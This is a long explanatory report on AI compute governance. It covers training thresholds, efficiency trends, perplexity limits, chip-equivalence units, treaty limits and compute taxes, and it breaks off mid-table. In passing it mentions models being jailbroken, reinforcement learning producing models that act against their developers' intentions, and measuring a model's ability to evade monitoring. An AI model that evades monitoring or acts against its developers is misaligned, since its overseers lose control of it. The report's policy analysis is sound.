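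A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies. If three of them each handled 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, none would see a total above 10²⁵, although the whole run would total 1.2 × 10²⁵. If a developer owns its data centres, there may be no independent company to ask. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, which is a further difficulty for the EU. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as evidence.

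## Why fixed training thresholds go out of date, 2024 to 2026

A legal threshold for training compute works only if the models above it are mostly the ones that need scrutiny, and accurate counting can't ensure that. Governments first chose thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations in 2023 and 2024. Since then, operations have become cheaper, and developers have learned to get more capability out of each one.

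### Training compute as a first filter

The argument for using training compute starts from scaling laws, a pattern measured across many language models in which errors in predicting text shrink at a fairly regular rate as compute increases. Heim and Koessler argue that models with smaller errors tend to have more abilities, including dangerous ones such as automated hacking. People also rely on such models more, so failures do more harm. A compute threshold spares most small companies because large training runs are expensive. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

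Heim and Koessler admit that compute is a crude guide to a model's capabilities and an even cruder one to its risks, so they would use it only as a first filter. The developer of a model above the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions could apply from the start, as long as the regulator could drop them later.

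Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticised such limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the American limit of 10²⁶ operations, so that limit was a guess about future models.

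One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B, released a year later with 8 billion parameters, outperformed it. Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters but used about 5 times as much training compute, because Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10²³. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would still have placed the weaker model higher.

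Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents the laws, which mostly use the limits to trigger reporting and testing. This is a good answer to the complaint about harmless models above a limit, since a false alarm only means some tests and paperwork for the developer. The reply is weaker on dangerous models below the limit, which may never face the required tests. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to gradually make the limits less effective, so much of the dispute is about how fast capable models drop below them.

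### Cheaper hardware and better algorithms

As hardware gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed limit. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. It would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for H800s in its V3 report. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, the same run would cost $3.5 million after four years. Many more companies could then afford it, although their models might be unremarkable by then. US officials kept raising the MTOPS limits for the same reason.

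Lower precision makes fixed training thresholds go out of date faster. On GB300s at 4-bit precision and 30% utilisation, the training run would cost about $3.7 million, assuming $6 per chip-hour.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a capable model stay below the limit. To measure their contribution, Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute, then estimates how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is:

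compute after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

| Years after the original run | Compute to match it, at sixfold a year (FLOP) | The same in H100-hours | Compute to match it, if efficiency doubles every 16 months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 70 million | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 12 million | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 0.33 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

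The last column uses the slower rate in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. OpenAI researchers found the same rate in 2020 for image-recognition models built between 2012 and 2019, so it is probably too slow for today's language models. At sixfold a year, a developer could match the original model using less training compute than the EU limit of 10²⁵ operations after about 15 months. At the slower rate, this would take almost four and a half years.

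The three-year figure in the sixfold column is the least certain. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Part of an efficiency gain measured on the largest models could therefore disappear in a training run 200 times smaller.

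The two trends call for opposite corrections. A limit that started at 10²⁶ would have to fall by a factor of six every year to keep covering models of a given capability. It would have to rise by a factor of about four every year, the growth rate that Heim and Koessler report, to keep covering only the few largest training runs. After two years the first limit would be 2.8 × 10²⁴ and the second 1.6 × 10²⁷, almost 600 times as high.

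The right correction to a threshold depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even after much stronger models appear, but a model that finds software flaws may become less dangerous once defenders have used stronger models to fix those flaws. Heim and Koessler would lower a threshold as algorithms improve, but raise it if models near the threshold turned out to pose little risk or if it began to burden many small developers.

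### Anthropic's disclosure

By late 2026, capable models could be trained with less compute than the American limit of 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the state of the art. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the lower compute to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to a model's capabilities.

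The count covers reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In many cases the total was considerably below 10²⁶. A reply to the post notes possible exceptions: Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

California's law applies to any developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, so a single large model brings the whole company under it. But some duties apply only when the company releases a model that is itself above the limit. The company would not have to publish the same report for a more efficient model that has similar abilities but falls below the limit.

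IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The disclosure is easier to trust because Anthropic is arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

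A model below the limit can also be risky for reasons unrelated to efficiency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that California's limit did not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (get to ignore their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This vulnerability depends on the developer's safety work, so no limit on compute would identify it.

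### Computing after training

Training thresholds also leave out inference, the computing a model does when people use it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found no duty tied to inference in the EU AI Act's compute threshold or in Executive Order 14110. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 2 FLOP for each of its 37 billion active parameters to generate a token, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Generating 100 trillion tokens for users would take 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the training total, but the total counted toward a legal threshold would still be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

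This would matter little if inference only repeated what the model could already do. But extra inference can also make a model more capable, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 5% of its attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

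1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

When a user runs a model 100 times on the same problem, the user pays for 100 times as much computing, but the training total doesn't change. The extra attempts help less when they repeat the same mistake or when nobody can easily check the answer.

Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can use much more inference. This hundredfold saving is not based on measurements. The paper describes two other ways that capability can grow after training. Developers can build a model into an "agent" that uses software tools and keeps a memory of its work, or compress a model to run on an ordinary computer.

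Regulators could in principle monitor inference instead. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. But the methods depend heavily on cooperation, and none would be adequate against a technically capable government that ran the models itself. Cloud companies could report large training runs, but monitoring inference would require them to check huge numbers of small requests, which would intrude on users' privacy. They also couldn't check models that people download and run at home.

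Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first screen, a position close to Heim and Koessler's. But this screen becomes less reliable as more of a model's ability comes from inference.

### Changing the limit

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change it to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as test results or the number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. The exact number matters less if the Commission uses these powers.

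California's definition stays fixed until the legislature changes it. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether and how to update it, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that the department must consider similar limits in federal and international law. At a sixfold yearly gain, a limit that was right at one review would be six times too high by the next, before legislators had started on a new bill.

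Lowering the American limit to 10²⁵ would make up for about 15 months of progress at that rate, and would also cover more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a draft federal bill with this limit would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most recent Claude models can't be that big, although other companies' largest models may be.

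Sacks and Anthropic each describe one of the two trends. As hardware gets cheaper, a limit of 10²⁵ will reach smaller companies, and as algorithms improve, a limit of 10²⁶ will miss more capable models. Combining a lower limit with a revenue test could avoid much of the first problem. California already reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue test can miss a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and few customers.

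A limit on spending would cover such a laboratory. At $2 per H100-hour, the $100 million in New York's original test would have paid for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If hardware prices halved, the same amount would pay for twice as many operations, so cheaper hardware alone would not push more companies over the limit. But better algorithms would let developers build the same model for less money, and the limit would no longer cover it.

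Heim and Koessler suggest adding a count of users to catch the most widely used models, which the pending H.R. 8094 would also do. That number isn't available until after release, so a regulator cannot use it as an early warning.

Hooker would instead let the limit move automatically, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other signs of risk. Legislators would not have to choose a new number, but last year's most dangerous model could drop out of the covered group just because larger ones had appeared.

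### Effective compute and capability tests

A law could also adjust the operation count for better algorithms. Researchers call the result effective compute:

effective compute = training operations × efficiency relative to a reference year

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, using methods six times as efficient as those of the reference year. The effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁶, above a limit of 10²⁶. If the methods are four times as efficient, the effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵, below the limit.

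The multiplier is hard to find. An industry average would overstate the efficiency of slow developers and understate that of fast ones. A separate figure for each developer would require that developer to train models with old and new methods and compare them. Given Davidson's point about scale, the result would depend on the models' size. The developer would also have a reason to choose the comparison with the lowest result.

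Improvements made after pre-training can also make a model more capable while barely raising its operation count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of the compute of pre-training. An effective-compute figure would need another multiplier to include them.

Testing what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, avoids these conversions because the same test applies however the developer trained the model. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and tests are much harder to run and interpret than an operation count. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have little reason to look for everything its model can do. Heim and Koessler therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to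 decide what happens next. Based on Anthropic's figures, the compute threshold in such a system probably now has to be well below 10²⁶ operations.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. During pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. At 60% it would be 0.51, so lower is better.

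OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on "common limits" for training, measured by log-perplexity, and not go past each one until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Log-perplexity reflects the result of pre-training rather than the effort, so a developer can't get around the limits with more efficient algorithms. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki's prediction that important new capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

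Such a limit would have to be very precise. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's tests of 13 models on text from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the older rate and about seven weeks at the newer one.

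Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected to relying on this measure alone, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported by 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Radar Digital:

| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
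| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Radar Digital cautions that the evaluators did not test all the models under the same settings, but differences in settings seem unlikely to explain gaps of 10 points or more.

Kaplan also worries that companies restricted in pre-training would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and sees flawed ones as a cause of some recent incidents.

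His other objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler versions would be harder to find.

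Even honestly reported figures can be hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(*p*) add up to 120 for each. If one model divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this if both companies used the same test text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could put together a shared set of texts fairly easily.

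They are more concerned about algorithms that companies discover but can't use while the limit is in force, because capabilities could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. They still favour the proposal because they think a flawed limit would gain some time and companies could improve it later. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and would have independent evaluators inside the laboratories check these measurements.

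## Adding up different chips in a common unit, 2022 to 2026

Governments and treaty inspectors may need a single total for the computing capacity of a fleet that includes GPUs and TPUs from several makers and generations. Adding them up requires a conversion rate between chips, and the choice of rate can change the total by more than half.

### What the OECD counts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has been looking for a measure of national AI computing capacity since the early 2020s. Its early article *Measuring compute capacity* found no widely used definition and used the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Fewer than 31 countries had a machine on the 2021 list. But the list leaves out many commercial AI clusters, because their owners don't enter them.

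The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) concluded that nobody had been able to define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute", because AI systems combine so many kinds of hardware and software. It also describes problems that a perfect unit would not solve. Officials have to decide whether a data centre is domestic if a foreign company owns it, or if local companies rent it but it is abroad, and they have to separate AI from other work. One large cloud company estimated that its business customers spent 7% to 10% of their computing budgets on AI. About 40% of that AI spending went to CPU-based machines, which a count of GPUs and TPUs would have missed.

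A questionnaire wouldn't have helped much either. In the OECD's survey, only 27% of respondents said they measured their AI computing capacity, and another 22% said they did so irregularly.

The OECD therefore counted cloud regions, using information that cloud companies already publish. A cloud region is an area where a company rents out computing from one or more data centres, and the company's website lists the types of chip available there. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that this method costs little and is transparent, whereas owners of private and government clusters often publish nothing. A 2023 pilot study found 187 regions in 39 economies, run by six companies. Thirteen OECD members had cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The other members had neither, although some may have had private clusters.

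The OECD's *AI compute* describes the current version, which counts smaller units called availability zones. The OECD sorts chips into four tiers: those that can train models, those that can only fine-tune and run them, those that can only run them, and those unsuitable for AI. It assigns each zone the tier of its best chip.

The tiers are broad. The top tier includes both the A100 and the B300, although the B300's peak 16-bit performance is seven times the A100's. The second tier is for chips that can't train models, and it includes the V100, yet Epoch AI describes a 2020 image model that took about 2,500 V100-days to train. Google's TPU v3 appears in two tiers.

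The larger problem is that the OECD counts a zone with eight H100s the same as a zone with 100,000, because cloud companies don't disclose how many chips they have. Companies can use the OECD's figures to find where to rent a suitable chip, but the figures don't measure how much computing a country has.

### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates quantities. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by peak performance at 8 bits:

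H100-equivalents = number of chips × chip's dense 8-bit peak ÷ H100's dense 8-bit peak

Google's Ironwood TPU, for example, has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so one Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch chose 8 bits because it believes the major AI companies now use that precision widely for both training and inference. Epoch calls the unit an imperfect proxy because a chip's real speed can differ from its specifications.

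Epoch's main recent figures are:

- **World total:** more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which came out in January 2026.
- **Google's TPUs:** about 800,000 chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.
- **Growth:** the computing power of the chips that companies sell each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.
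- **National shares:** 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This estimate uses customs records, which avoid the OECD's problem because they cover quantities.

The number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and the high end of its 90% range is usually about twice the low end. For AI developers, Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* also uses the power capacity of their data centres. How many chips a given capacity can run depends on the type of chip. Epoch says a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. On that basis, 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 H100s, at 700 watts each, or about 36,000 GB300s, at 1,400 watts each. The GB300s would count as about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

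The definition of an H100-equivalent has also changed. In October 2024, Epoch's *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used 16-bit performance. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while the TPU v4 is no faster. A TPU v4 was therefore worth 0.28 H100-equivalents under the old definition and is worth 0.14 under the new one. A law that used the unit would have to include the formula, because the name could refer to either definition.

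Other analysts leave out slower chips altogether. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of forecasts about AI development, includes only chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4, which excludes Nvidia's H20. A million H20s would count as zero in that forecast, as 150,000 H100-equivalents under Epoch's formula, and as 1.2 million by memory bandwidth.

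### One fleet, four totals

Suppose a country has 1,000 H100s, 1,000 Ironwoods and 10,000 of the much older V100s. Their specifications are:

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion per second) | 8-bit peak (trillion per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Ironwood | 2,300 | 4,600 | 36,800 | 7,400 |
| V100 | 125 | 63 | 2,000 | 900 |

The calculation assumes that Ironwood is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 and has a memory bandwidth of 7,400 GB/s. The V100 is slower at 8 bits than at 16 because its tensor cores handle only 16-bit numbers and its ordinary units have to do the 8-bit arithmetic.

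Dividing each figure by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips gives four totals, in H100s:

| Part of the fleet | By 16-bit peak | By 8-bit peak | By TPP | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 Ironwoods | 2,326 | 2,324 | 2,324 | 2,209 |
| 10,000 V100s | 1,264 | 318 | 1,263 | 2,687 |
| **Total** | **4,590** | **3,642** | **4,587** | **5,896** |

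The highest total is 62% above the lowest, and almost all of the difference comes from the V100s. They make up 9% of the fleet's capacity by peak 8-bit performance and 46% by memory bandwidth. The 8-bit figure is debatable, because a V100 could do 8-bit work on its faster 16-bit circuits. Counting it that way would double the V100s' contribution to 632 and raise the total to 3,956.

Epoch says the choice of precision usually matters little, because most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves. The H100 and Ironwood do this, but the V100 and Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, do not. If the country replaced its 1,000 H100s with 1,000 Rubins, its 16-bit total would rise by 66%, to about 7,600. Its 8-bit total, which had been the lower of the two, would more than triple, to about 11,500.

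Worldwide growth rates also depend on the measure. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index for inference based on memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while total 8-bit peak performance grew 2.6-fold.

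Measured speeds can contradict all four conversions. AMD's MI325X is worth 1.3 H100s by peak 8-bit speed and 1.8 by memory bandwidth. But in tests published on *GPU comparison*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the H100 generated more text per chip. As the required speed for each user rose, the H100's output went from 13% more than the MI325X's to almost three times as much. The H100 system handled at least 650 requests at once and the MI325X system at most about 41, so the results reflect software and system design as well as the chips.

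### Chips that keep data in on-chip memory

The conversions differ most for chips that hold a model's weights on the processor, in a fast type of memory called SRAM. Such designs are now in commercial use. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, runs models for OpenAI, and that Nvidia absorbed Groq's design in a $20 billion deal.

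Groq's first chip can do about 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as 0.38 H100s under Epoch's formula. If chips are compared by memory bandwidth instead, it counts as zero H100s when only DRAM is included, because it has none, and as 24 when its SRAM is included.

The chip's weakness is that it holds only 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 but needs at least 305 Groq chips. Suppose those 305 chips divide the model's layers among them and serve 305 users, so that each chip is working on one user's token at any moment. Ignoring stored conversation data and delays between chips, each user receives about 1,140 tokens per second, and the whole machine generates about 348,000. The number of H100s with the same total output depends on how they share the work:

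| Users per H100 | Tokens per second for each user | H100s needed for the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 7,300 |
| 300 | 47 | 25 |

Users can share an H100 with almost no loss of speed for each, because the chip reuses each weight for all of them. By this estimate, 25 H100s could replace the 305 Groq chips if only total output mattered. But the Groq machine serves a single user about 24 times as fast as an H100 does, and adding more H100s that each hold the whole model would not increase their speed for that user.

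Epoch's formula rates the Groq machine as equal to 116 H100s. That is about right when both machines have enough users to keep their arithmetic units busy, but it doesn't reflect the Groq machine's speed advantage. A regulator worried about the total amount of AI work could therefore accept the 8-bit measure, but one worried about very fast AI agents would need a separate limit on speed per user, or on memory bandwidth that includes SRAM.

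### Are operations on different chips equal?

Some hardware specialists argue that an operation on one chip design can be worth more than an operation on another, so totals in FLOP/s combine operations that aren't equivalent. One example is a chip from the South Korean company FuriosaAI that works with tensor contractions, which extend matrix multiplication to blocks of numbers with three or more dimensions. Supporters say each operation on such a chip achieves more per unit of data.

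Multiplying a block of 8 × 16 × 32 numbers by a 32 × 64 table gives a result with 8 × 16 × 64 entries. Each entry takes 32 multiplications and 32 additions, so the whole calculation takes 524,288 FLOP. A GPU can treat the block as eight separate 16 × 32 tables and do eight ordinary matrix multiplications of 65,536 FLOP each, which also total 524,288 FLOP.

The amount of data that the chip reads from memory can differ, however:

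- If it reads the 32 × 64 table once, it reads 4,096 + 2,048 = 6,144 numbers.
- If it reads the table again for each of the eight multiplications, it reads 4,096 + 8 × 2,048 = 20,480 numbers.

The more efficient method does 85 operations per number read, compared with 26 for the other, so it runs about 3.3 times as fast if memory bandwidth is the limit. Both methods do the same arithmetic, so the difference is in utilisation. Good GPU software also avoids rereading the table, so this gain is not unique to the contraction chip.

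Other differences come from the operations themselves or from how chipmakers count them. A legal definition can settle these by stating the precision, excluding the skipped operations that "sparse" ratings include, and counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

Changing the definition of an operation can't settle differences in utilisation, because they depend on the software and the job. Suppose two chips each have a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, but on a certain model one sustains 60% of its peak and the other 30%. The first chip is equivalent to two of the second for that model, but perhaps to less than one for another model. The specialists are therefore right that equal peaks don't mean equal capacity.

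Their remedy is to track each type of design separately, with its own bottlenecks in memory, manufacturing and software. That should improve forecasts, since an SRAM chip and a GPU are unlikely to improve at the same rate. It would be less useful in a quota or a treaty, which must eventually combine the designs. Separate limits would also create new boundaries between chip types, as happened in 2006 when export officials gave vector processors three times the weight of other chips. Publishing two totals for each fleet, one for peak operations and one for memory bandwidth, would give much of the benefit with less complexity.

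### Limits in proposed international agreements

The choice of unit would have direct consequences in a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits on computing. Those four, all from 2025, are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. A dash means the survey lists no limit.

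| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | – | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

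"Regulated" means subject to monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues and subject to licensing in the other two. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for later modifications that make a model more capable, however much computing the modifications use.

The limit of 16 H100s is by far the lowest for hardware. It corresponds to two standard eight-GPU servers. To apply it to other chips, an inspector would need a conversion rule, and the table shows how many chips of each type would stay within the limit under four possible rules. (Rubin's memory bandwidth is about 22,000 GB/s.)

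| Chip | By 16-bit peak | By 8-bit peak | By TPP | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 126 | 502 | 126 | 59 |
| H20 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 13 |
| Ironwood | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Rubin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The inspector would also need to know which chips count and which to add together. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators, leaving out CPUs and gaming GPUs. If the rule adds up chips by building, an owner could stay under the limit by putting 15 H100s in each of several buildings. If it adds them up by owner, a cloud company would exceed the limit even if no customer had access to more than a few chips.

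The limits in FLOP/s need the same grouping rules and a stated numerical precision. The combined peak of about 101 H100s or 25 Rubins is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits, but at 8 bits about 51 H100s or 6 Rubins are enough. The limits would also have to specify whether they apply to peak or achieved speed, because achieving 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits takes about 253 H100s at 40% utilisation.

For the training limits, an inspector would need access to the developer's records and rules on what the total includes, such as synthetic data and failed runs. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP also needs a rule for where the original training ends. Five companies could in turn each add 3 × 10²² FLOP to the same model and together exceed the limit without any of them exceeding it alone. The licence for modifications would need a capability test and a minimum improvement that counts.

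The hardware limits also have to be consistent with the training limits. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. They would reach the monitoring limit of 10²² in 18 days and the post-training ban of 10²³ in about six months, so someone could violate the ban with too few chips to reach the hardware limit. A cluster just below Aguirre's licensing limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten months. The limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues is ten times lower, and a cluster just below it would take about eight years to do the same training.

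Inspectors must also be able to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

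A limit of 16 H100s would depend on tracking chips from the factory, because nobody could find a group that small from outside. The number of chips with no known owner is also hard to state. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data on 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", of which 15.7 million have a known owner. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, Epoch's usual unit. If so, the remaining 4.5 million could be 4.5 million H100s or about 500,000 Rubins.

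The precision used to count FLOP/s could determine whether satellites are enough to detect violations of the ban on clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The limit equals about 10,100 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 5,050 at 8-bit. Satellites can probably spot the larger cluster but might miss the smaller one.

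## Proposed taxes on computing and the units they use, 1990s to 2026

US bills from 2026 would tax AI by the dollar, the kilowatt-hour or the kilobyte, and a candidate for governor of California proposed a charge on tokens. The idea of taxing digital activity by a physical unit goes back to the 1990s, when the proposed unit was the bit.

### The bit tax

In 1994 Arthur Cordell and Ran Ide, two Canadian writers on technology policy, proposed a tax on every bit of data that crossed a telephone, cable or satellite network. They feared that computers would replace workers, whose wages supply much of a government's tax revenue. Their proposal came more than twenty years before Bill Gates suggested a robot tax on similar grounds in 2017. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, traces the idea of a compute tax to Gates's suggestion.

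Cordell suggested a rate of 0.000001 cents per bit. A 10-kilobyte document contains 80,000 bits, so the tax on sending it would have been 0.08 cents. The network companies would have metered the traffic and collected the tax.

The number of bits is a poor measure of their value. A 10-kilobyte contract might settle a sale worth millions, while the tax on a one-gigabyte film that rents for a few dollars would have been $80. Compressing the film to half its size would have halved the tax.

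An expert group under the economist Luc Soete recommended in 1996 that the European Commission study the bit tax. The Commission rejected it in 1997, mainly because value-added tax already applied to online sales. In 1998 the US Congress barred most state and local taxes on internet access, along with taxes that singled out online trade. The United Nations Development Programme proposed the bit tax again in 1999, at one cent per hundred 10-kilobyte emails, to pay for internet access in poor countries, but governments didn't adopt it. Hungary announced a tax of 150 forints (about 60 US cents) per gigabyte in October 2014 and withdrew it within two weeks, after mass protests.

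### Possible tax bases

The main American proposals of 2026 use several different bases:

| Proposal | What it would measure | Rate | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
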